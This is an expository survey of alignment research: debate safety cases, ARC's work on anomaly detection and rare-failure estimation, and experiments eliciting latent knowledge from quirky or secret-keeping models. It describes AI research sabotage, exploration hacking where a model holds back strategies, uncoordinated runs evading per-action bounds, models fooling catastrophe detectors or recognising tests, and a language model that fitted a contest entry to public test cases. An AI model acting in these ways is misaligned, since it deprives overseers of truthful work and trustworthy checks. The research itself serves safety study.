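Some researchers hope to get true answers from an AI without translating its internal variables. In AI debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a weaker judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The judge may be a person or a model that imitates one. The debate is usually recursive, which means the debaters pick one disputed step of the argument, then a disputed step within that one, until they reach a question the judge can settle. For example, if one AI writes a large program and the other claims it has a bug, they might end up arguing about which version of a library is installed, which a person can check without reading the rest of the code.

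*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use, in which each claim either rests directly on evidence or splits into smaller claims. This one is a sketch, and some of its boxes for evidence are blank. It also lists "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

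### The four main claims

The sketch imagines an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre. The main danger considered is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The claim that it will not cause an unacceptable outcome depends on four others:

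1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim needs a proof that good players exist and don't require unrealistic computing power. Developers can then measure whether training is still improving the players. But the players may have stopped improving because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never raise a certain kind of objection. The case needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the players are not passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to get one. One of their ideas is to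 stop training Alice, the debater who defends an answer, while continuing to train Bob, her critic. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably playing her best. This test is weak if Bob is holding back too, since training can't reinforce an objection he never makes.

For the second claim, nobody can check the answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary process that follows every branch of every argument and consults a judge at the end of each one. The claim then needs a proof that the best play in a debate gives almost the same answers as this exhaustive process, and other evidence that the exhaustive process's answers are mostly true. Trial debates in mathematics could reveal some of the judges' biases, though people may have different biases about questions with no known answer. Some truths may also be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's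 sense of which experiment is worth running.

The third claim depends on continued training. Every answer the agent gives during use becomes the subject of a debate, and developers regularly retrain the agent on the results.

The fourth claim needs an analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would require. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 2,000 actions per run, that 0.1% of them are bad, and that sabotage requires 20 bad actions in one run. The agent then averages only two bad actions per run, but the average would be the same if it behaved perfectly in nine runs and took 20 bad actions in the tenth. The argument therefore fails if runs can coordinate. Resetting the datacentre makes this harder, but copies of the same model might arrive at the same plan without exchanging messages.

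Debate also leaves some errors in the training objective, which changes the bound from Christiano's low-stakes argument. If ε′ is the fraction of wrong answers that remains, the shortfall is at most a constant multiple of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The new second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, faster than the first, so in a long deployment most of the bound comes from the errors that debate failed to remove.

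### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail even when both debaters know that an answer is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number has factors but doesn't find them. Alice divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, which would take far too long. He has to guess which one in every round, and one wrong guess leads the debate into intervals where Alice's claims are true.

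This is an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters. It threatens the second claim because a real debate would not expose Alice's lie, even though an exhaustive one would.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He gives a probability for each of Alice's subclaims, and Alice then has to pick one and say whether it is too high or too low. If there are ten intervals, Bob can give each about a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't reliably point out a mistake and gains almost nothing by lying.

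If Bob lies instead, his probabilities eventually contradict each other or the judge. The rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice gains more from exposing him than she lost earlier. This works only if her argument is stable. Let s be the smallest number such that, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability sε of being wrong. A smaller s means a more stable argument. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If that quarter were chosen at random, each supporting study would have a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly be wrong, so s = 4. In a proof with 100 steps, one wrong step is enough, so s = 100. Bob could then misstate the probability of each step by only one percentage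 point and still be completely wrong about the conclusion.

The main theorem says that in a debate with d levels, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and whose arguments are stable gets an expected reward of at least 1/s^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Against any fixed strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

P(Alice's answer is correct) / s^(d+1) + η,

where η is smaller for a larger Bob. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety, since an unstable argument loses even if it is true.

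The theorem is weaker support for training than it may seem. The proof's bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that nobody can run, because every step requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, which is only part of the first claim. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that was caused by an earlier definition of stability.

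*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a strategy that he can compute from the structure of Alice's argument. Alice states an answer to each subclaim. Bob wins immediately if s exceeds an agreed limit, and otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more. If Alice has lied, he has at least a 1/s chance in each round of picking another lie, so over d rounds he catches her with probability at least 1/s^d. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, s is about 4, and three similar rounds catch a lie at least once in about 64 debates. If only 50 support it, s is 50 and the guarantee falls to once in 125,000. The protocol also makes honesty the best policy on each question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average.

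Li and colleagues also proved that a protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions needs on the order of s^d questions to check an argument reliably. Cleverer debate rules can't avoid this requirement, so the stability assumption is not just a weakness of the first protocol.

### Which claims the theorems support

| Claim | Evidence it needs | State in the 2025 sketch | What the debate theorems add |
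|---|---|---|---|
| Good players exist at a realistic computing cost | Theorem | Proof expected | A proof for stable arguments |
| Training has stopped improving the players | Empirical | Measurable | Nothing |
| Ordinary training can find good players | Theorem and experiments | Weak evidence | A strategy for Bob that is easier to compute |
| The players are not holding back | Open | No known method | Nothing |
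| The best play matches the exhaustive debate | Theorem | Proof expected | A proof for stable arguments |
| Small errors don't change the conclusion | Open | Evidence left blank | An exact definition and a limit on other protocols |
| The exhaustive debate finds the truth | Empirical | Trial debates proposed | Nothing |
| The error rate stays low during use | Empirical | Argued from continued training | Nothing |
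| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Threat analysis and calculation | Argued for low-stakes uses | Nothing |

To illustrate how much one solution contributes, suppose the protocol works with probability 0.4, the players are not holding back with probability 0.3, and the remaining claims about truth, deployment and stakes hold with probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. These numbers are invented. If the claims are independent, the whole case holds with probability 0.04. A better protocol that works with probability 0.9 raises this to 0.09. Solving exploration hacking, so that the players are certain not to hold back, would raise it to 0.30 with the better protocol and 0.13 with the old one.

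A new protocol can also fail to solve a problem that another protocol solves. For example, Alice might use "test data" to mean different sets of examples in different subclaims, so that every subclaim is true but the conclusion is false. Debates with cross-examination penalize this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

It is also unclear how many useful arguments are stable. When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol to other alignment researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes replied that it doesn't solve her original examples. She wanted a way to distinguish true arguments with many fragile steps from lies that look like them, not just a way to reject every suspicious argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving can show that a stable argument exists when enough independent evidence supports a claim, but whether people can find such evidence in practice is an empirical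 question. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the judge can't see the proof, but he wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like even there. If many research questions have no stable arguments, the system will be safe but often useless, and developers may prefer one that answers them.

Barnes added that even a protocol that could make her distinction would fall short of ELK, because a model may know things that it can't support with an argument people can understand. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, which largely leaves out knowledge that never enters the debate. Irving also acknowledged that Bob needs access to what Alice knows. The theory assumes that they are the same or similar models, and a much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob can't answer.

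### Whether one claim contains the whole problem

A commenter on the post *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* objected that the sketch moves much of the difficulty into the exploration guarantee. If a model knew a password that people could check but random guessing would never find, a guarantee covering every case would have to make the model reveal it. The commenter thinks this is almost as hard as eliciting arbitrary knowledge, including translating between the model's concepts and human ones. If so, debate would rely on something close to a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

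This is a serious objection to a worst-case guarantee. Buhl and colleagues could accept a weaker guarantee, since they assume a slightly superhuman agent and tolerate some errors. They also think exploration is a better-defined problem than scheming, because developers only have to show that a model isn't forgoing reward in a known game. But if debaters keep improving with more training, as the commenter expects, developers would still need to know how much skill is enough.

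Later work addresses other parts of the case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate gives a weak judge better training labels than seeing the answer alone. It also cites earlier experiments with four oversight games, in which every method worked less often as the overseen system became stronger. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing stronger AIs should centre on learning, where the proof that a good Bob exists helps least. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can play honestly and still disclose information it shouldn't.

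True answers may not be enough for safety either. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects the argument that people could solve alignment by asking a truthful AI what to do. Buhl and colleagues likewise leave open how far honest answers would lead to aligned actions. Their fourth claim also fails in high-stakes uses, where one error could be disastrous, and they expect these to include uses of the most dangerous superhuman systems. Their main hope is that earlier systems can do alignment research under low-stakes conditions.

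*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally, because alignment researchers tend to use them to justify a finished system, while engineers in other safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because it specifies how to train and deploy the agent. But the sketch starts from a favoured technique and examines only one threat, research sabotage, in detail.

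### Whether a list of assumptions establishes relevance

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau describes how researchers can choose subproblems deliberately. They break a safety case into the assumptions it needs, then turn those into precise theoretical statements or clean tests that many people can work on. A subproblem chosen this way has a stated connection to safety, so critics can attack a particular step in the argument, as Barnes and the commenter on exploration hacking both did, instead of calling the whole project irrelevant.

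But the stated connection between a subproblem and AI risk can still be weak. The sketch gives exploration hacking a single branch, which might contain most of the alignment problem, and someone must also show that no branch is missing. In its research agenda, UK AISI plans to combine theoretical guarantees with tests of models' behaviour and internals, which could help if these kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. Writing out the assumptions therefore shows where the doubts about relevance lie but doesn't resolve them. For debate, those doubts are now mainly about exploration, human judgement and how many questions have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues say they aren't confident that the gaps in their case can be closed.

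## How ARC's problem narrowed after 2021

In 2021, ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, put the chance of a worst-case solution to ELK at about 50% and the chance that researchers would make major progress within a year at about 25%. ARC has not announced a solution, but this doesn't refute either forecast, because a solution may still exist and Christiano thought major progress within the year was unlikely. ARC has since moved on from ELK in its original form. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as making philosophical sense but reports trouble translating it into experiments on current models. ARC's later problems are mostly easier to test, but solving any of them would make an AI safer only under further assumptions.

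### Detecting an unusual reason

In 2022, ARC stopped requiring that a model answer questions. Suppose people collect many plans for the SmartVault that they are sure will keep the diamond safe. For these plans, the predictor forecasts a video of a diamond because it represents a diamond in front of the camera. A detector would then check whether the forecast for a new plan has the same reason behind it. If the new plan would let a thief tape a photograph over the lens, the predictor would forecast the same video for a different reason, and the detector would raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

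Number theory has a simple example of one result with two causes. If n is prime, then n divides aⁿ − a for every whole number a. The number 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17, is not prime but has the same property, because its prime factors are all different and subtracting one from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. ARC's detector would have to distinguish these two causes without anyone defining "prime" for it.

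A detector like this would spare developers from finding "the diamond" among the predictor's variables, which was the hard part of ontology identification. But they would have to assume that their trusted plans include no unnoticed thefts, that tampering always counts as a new reason, and that harmless novelty does not. The last assumption is strong, since moving the diamond to another shelf also changes why the camera shows it.

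The new problem was also less precise than ELK, which has three formal conditions. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer says nobody has managed to turn anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He thinks anomaly detection would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic, though ARC has mostly put the idea "on the back burner".

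### Explanations weaker than proofs

A detector that compares reasons needs those reasons in a form a computer can use. Proofs would work, but large networks are usually too complicated for people to prove much about. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), ARC turned to heuristic arguments, in which quantities are presumed unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Mathematicians use such arguments to predict that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, though nobody has proved it. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If the primality of N and of N + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in every 430 numbers. The same calculation for ever larger numbers predicts infinitely many pairs. Adding facts improves the estimate. If N is an odd prime, then N + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime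 and changes the estimate to one in 215. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on brings it to about one in 325.

ARC hopes to explain a neural network by starting from a crude assumption of independence and adding the structure that makes the assumption wrong. This gave it a mathematical object to study in place of the vague word "reason". The approach depends on the assumption that whenever a network does something that would be wildly unlikely under a simple heuristic, there is a structural reason for it. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. Developers also have to be able to find the reason. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

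Jacob Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) made these explanations central to the programme and divided the work on them further. Researchers would have to measure how good an explanation is, prevent a search from selecting only favourable ones, and focus their effort on behaviour that could be catastrophic. They would also have to deal with weights that training has fitted to patterns in the data and that may have no neat structural explanation.

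### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

One use for such explanations is low probability estimation, which Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined exactly. Let M be a model, D a probability distribution over its inputs, and C a formal test that returns 1 if an output has some property, such as being dangerous. The task is to estimate efficiently

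p = Pr_{x∼D}[C(M(x)) = 1].

The obvious way to estimate p, the probability of a bad output, is to run the model on n random inputs and count the bad outputs. This works if p is larger than about 1/n. If p is 10⁻¹⁰, a million samples will contain no bad output 9,999 times out of 10,000. The result will almost certainly be the same if p is 10⁻²⁰, so the count can't distinguish between the two probabilities. The difference matters for a model that gets a billion requests a day, because a failure with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would happen about once every ten days.

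Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models that predict one token, a word or part of a word, would choose a particular rare token. They compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, samples those more often than they would normally occur, and reduces their weight in the average to compensate. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal numbers, and calculates how often that distribution would yield the token. It can give an estimate without finding any input that produces the token. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

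This result is awkward for ARC because the better method requires someone to find the dangerous inputs. For example, a model might behave catastrophically only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor so far. Developers would want to remove that behaviour even though they couldn't produce the input that triggers it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by splitting a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, much as six successive one-in-ten chances make one in a million. It also introduces a scoring rule for comparing estimates across many orders of magnitude, since an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste auditors' time.

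Low probability estimation is a far more precise problem than ARC's earlier ones, because its answer is a number that researchers can check by brute force for moderately rare events. It could also help with inner alignment, which ARC's original plan left unsolved, by revealing failures too rare to appear in training. This partly explains why the funder Open Philanthropy took an interest in it.

But somebody now has to supply C and D. In the SmartVault, C would have to return 1 when the diamond is gone but the video looks fine. ELK was meant to detect that case, so the new problem requires, as an input, something very close to a solution to the old one.

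### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC set a standard for judging its estimates, which *ARC progress update* (Neyman, 2025) explains through a simple alignment scheme. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from a team of existing language models that investigate an AI's outputs. They then search for a distribution of inputs on which the AI does badly according to the detector, while training the AI to do well on that distribution. The two main problems Neyman sees are that an AI smarter than the detector could fool it and that sampling is too slow to measure rare catastrophes.

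His work is about the problem of rarity. Suppose C reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each condition has a one-in-a-million probability, and researchers can see from the network's structure that the conditions are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, measuring that probability directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

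Real networks will not divide so neatly, and Neyman doesn't expect people to understand their structure. He imagines an explanation that may be as long as the network and just as unreadable, which a program uses to calculate the estimate. ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such explanations always exist. Roughly, for every network design there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the network's weights θ there is an explanation π no longer than θ, such that G(θ, π, ε):

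1. takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² inputs;
2. is on average at least as accurate as sampling that many inputs;
3. is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. Winer illustrates it with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If somebody checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 100, a sampling estimate is 100/1,000, or 0.1. A mechanistic estimate starts from a heuristic argument that the average is zero and adjusts only for the numbers checked, which gives 100/2³⁰, or about 0.0000001. By the same rule, an AI's good behaviour on a hundred tests would be almost no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. This is the right way to treat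 test results from an AI that might recognise tests.

The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation π could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring G to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. A further version requires a program to build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training does, because otherwise an explanation might exist that nobody could find.

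The principle lets researchers tell clearly when they have failed, which they couldn't do when they were only looking for good explanations. But a method that only matched sampling would not help with rare catastrophes, because detecting an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would take about as much computation as ten billion runs. Neyman expects that a mechanistic method able to match sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones, because they have so much structure to exploit. This is the new bridging assumption, and the principle's usefulness for safety depends almost entirely on it.

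### What ARC has solved

ARC has met its standard for several kinds of random mathematical object. One problem was to estimate how much of a high-dimensional sphere satisfies a list of randomly chosen inequalities. The solution generalised to random logical formulas and to the permanents of random matrices (a permanent is a sum of products, similar to a determinant).

Its main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a simple function to the results. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights on random inputs without running the networks. The method describes each layer's activity by its cumulants, which include means, variances, covariances and more complicated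 correlations, and calculates them from the previous layer's cumulants. In a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, all cumulants beyond the variances and covariances are zero, so the higher ones measure how far the activity departs from that shape.

For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, so its advantage grows with the width of the network. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and a more common activation function, the method beat sampling at amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger still for rare outputs, the subject of low probability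 estimation.

The method is weaker on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for L hidden layers and cumulants up to order K, the relative error is at most a constant multiple of (L/n)^K. For K = 3 and fixed n, going from 4 layers to 32 would raise this bound 512-fold. The method's compute is also measured in arithmetic operations, and its running time is often longer than that of sampling because ARC has not optimised it for real hardware.

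The more important limitation is that a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no hidden goal for an estimator to expose. In trained networks, particular high-order correlations can become important, and the method would have to identify which ones to track. Neyman reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained, but not a complete solution.

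ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how hard fully trained networks are to analyze. The models ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For a 10-parameter model that takes two numbers, researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and compared the coefficients in each. They calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

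ARC also checks whether an explanation is complete by measuring, in bits, how surprising its remaining facts are. For this model, the signs and sizes of the weights contributed 14 bits, comparisons between coefficients 4, and two near-equalities about 22, for a total of 40. Training plausibly applied at least that much selection, so the explanation leaves no coincidence unexplained.

The largest model that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters, while leading language models have billions. Its researchers put substantial effort into understanding a model with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers. They identified neurons that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest with one number left out. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they couldn't account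 for most of the trained model's neurons or use what they knew to estimate its accuracy well. ARC says that matching sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough.

### Using language models on the problem

People can also give a problem with a numerical score to AI systems. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited entrants to improve on ARC's method for random networks, and encouraged them to use language models as much as they liked. ARC said it was holding the contest partly because the models were rapidly getting better at such problems. Its earlier prizes were for problems that were less central to its agenda or mainly educational. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) lists $50,000 in prizes for the first phase and $100,000 for the second, which closes on 17 October 2026.

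The contest has shown some of the limits of judging methods by a score. ARC warned at the start that entrants could cheat its tool for counting operations. One entrant, who left almost all the research to language models, found that one of them had fitted its method to the public test cases. Entrants also reported that ARC's published method did worse than methods based on sampling on networks with 32 layers. This agrees with ARC's statement that its methods break down as networks get deeper, but it means that a winning entry need not be mechanistic.

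ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside part of the prize money for whatever most improves ARC's understanding, and say that ARC is less interested in opaque code optimised by language models. In the discussion of *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Hilton suspects that ARC could extract useful insights from any algorithm that scored very well, but says this remains to be seen. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the first-phase entries when it opened the second phase, so the contest has not yet shown whether he is right.

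Language models have made it more valuable to state a problem precisely, because they can easily test thousands of ideas against a score. But the score is no more relevant than it was before. If language models solved the contest's problem, ARC would have better estimates for untrained networks but would still need a way to extend them to trained ones.

### Whether the link to safety survives

ARC defends its work on random networks by comparing it to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so explaining a random network is the base case. The inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation after each small change during training. If both worked, developers could train an AI directly on a mechanistic estimate of its failures. This could reduce the probability of a rare disaster that ordinary training might never encounter. Hilton expects the inductive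 step to be much harder than the base case.

The plan is coherent, and it explains why ARC studies networks that nobody would deploy. The analogy also shows that a base case establishes little on its own, since many false statements are true in the first case. Critics have questioned the goal as well as the method. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a note on ARC's research, calls it "pretty unclear" why a mechanistic way to estimate a network's average output would be so valuable.

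Winer proposes a pipeline for observing a network as it trains, estimating its chance of causing a catastrophe, and then training it to lower that chance. The pipeline needs four parts: general estimators, tools that turn a network's structure into explanations, a way to handle real data, and a formal statement of which outcomes are good. A fifth part, anomaly detection, is optional. Nearly all of ARC's published successes are in work on the estimators. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real data, although it now has definite technical questions about it. He says the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align an AI to.

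The pipeline also has to run during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, no analysis of the finished network would help, so ARC plans to record new structure as training creates it. ARC's method might therefore be no use to an auditor who receives only the finished model. Neyman says that doubling the cost of training would be "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". That would be a small price for humanity, but ARC's case for ELK rests partly on the fear that developers won't accept such costs voluntarily.

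The catastrophe detector is a more fundamental difficulty. Neyman hopes to protect it from a smarter AI by training the AI to get good verdicts from the detector only for the usual reason, which would require mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC is therefore counting on its least developed idea to solve the part of the problem that most resembles ELK. Until that idea works, even a perfect estimator would give only the probability that the detector raises an alarm, which leaves out any catastrophe the detector misses.

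## Laboratory experiments on reduced versions of ELK

ARC found it hard to turn ELK into experiments on current models, but other researchers have done so by simplifying the problem. ELK is about questions whose answers nobody can check, whereas experimenters need to check answers to tell whether a method works. They therefore choose questions they can answer, find or build a model that gives wrong or evasive answers to them, and withhold the right answers from the method they are testing. The method gets roughly the information the SmartVault's owner would have, such as reliable labels for easy cases. The experimenters then score its results against the withheld answers.

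The score is often an AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high score is relevant to ELK only if the model had the knowledge that the method is meant to recover, and only if the method would work where nobody knows the correct answers.

### Looking for truth without labels

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may repeat their mistakes even when its internal activity carries the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find that answer without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers its neurons produce). For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they run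 the model once with the answer "Yes" attached and once with "No". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training adjusts it to minimise

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe does not just detect which word came last.

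Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap. Burns and colleagues then put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was a small version of the ELK problem, because the model's output became less reliable while its activations still carried the answer.

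The method assumes that few features other than truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question can behave this way. If h is any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. A probe that detects whether the question has an even number of words therefore scores as well as one that detects the truth.

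The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training selects them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. When the prompts described only her general attitude, almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her view on the topic that attitude affected.

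A probe that reports Alice's opinion is a simple human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble separating what a model knows from what a character in the text believes. Their result is evidence against relying on consistency alone, but it does not show whether a few trustworthy labels would be enough to select the right probe.

### Fake diamonds and models with quirks

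Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the SmartVault in computer code. Each example is a short program in which a protector and a robber make changes to a vault that starts with a diamond in it. The program ends by printing three measurements: the highest shine in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's description mentions a diamond. In one example, the protector's code rewrites the shine and description checks so that they always pass. The robber then removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness stays behind, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

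A model learns to predict the measurements, and the researchers try to turn it into a detector of the real diamond. They have 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which are fakes like the one above. They have no true labels for the untrusted programs. On most of their four datasets, Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines, but none that achieved the maximum score.

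This is the closest experiment to ARC's story, since success means noticing a theft that every sensor misses. But the researchers wrote the tricks themselves, from 76 templates, instead of having an AI search for tricks that people would fail to understand. Anyone who reads the program can see where the diamond went.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum if its leading digit is one too high. They trained eight base models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

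The main test trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's output are the same, so the probe could learn to report either one. The SmartVault's owner faces the same ambiguity between a direct translator and a human simulator. Bob's questions show which one the probe has learned. Mallen and colleagues measured

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

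where the floor comes from a probe that learned Bob's answers and the ceiling from one that learned the correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap when only the name changed, and 75% when the questions also became harder. With an average floor of 0.53 and an average ceiling of 0.87, the 75% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. On science questions the same kind of probe recovered only 40%. CCS, trained without labels on all the questions, recovered 15%, which fits the criticism by Farquhar and colleagues.

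Mallen and colleagues also ran a small test of ARC's idea of detecting when a model gives an answer for an unusual reason. They fitted a statistical description to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions, then flagged new questions whose outputs looked different. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. However, every prompt that should have been flagged contained a name missing from the trusted prompts, so the method may have detected more than untruthfulness.

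The results offer some support for the hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will stay honest on harder ones. However, the models had at most 12 billion parameters, and their errors followed simple, deliberately chosen rules. Mallen and colleagues would value a probe even as one of several safeguards, but ARC wanted a reporter to fill a much stronger role.

### Secrets and the models that read them

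Later experiments used models trained to withhold information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, a game in which it hints at a secret word without saying it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt. The researchers recovered it both by examining the network's internals and by using only its inputs and outputs. Because the simpler methods, which didn't examine the internals, also worked, the secret was not well hidden, and this result alone is weak evidence about whether ELK methods are needed.

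Karvonen, Chua and colleagues went further and trained a second language model to take the first one's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. In the opening example of *Activation Oracles* (2025), this second model reveals that a suspect model is playing Taboo and that the word is "tree". It is the closest thing yet to ARC's reporter because it answers whatever question it is given. A related tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into words and is trained by reconstructing the activation from those words.

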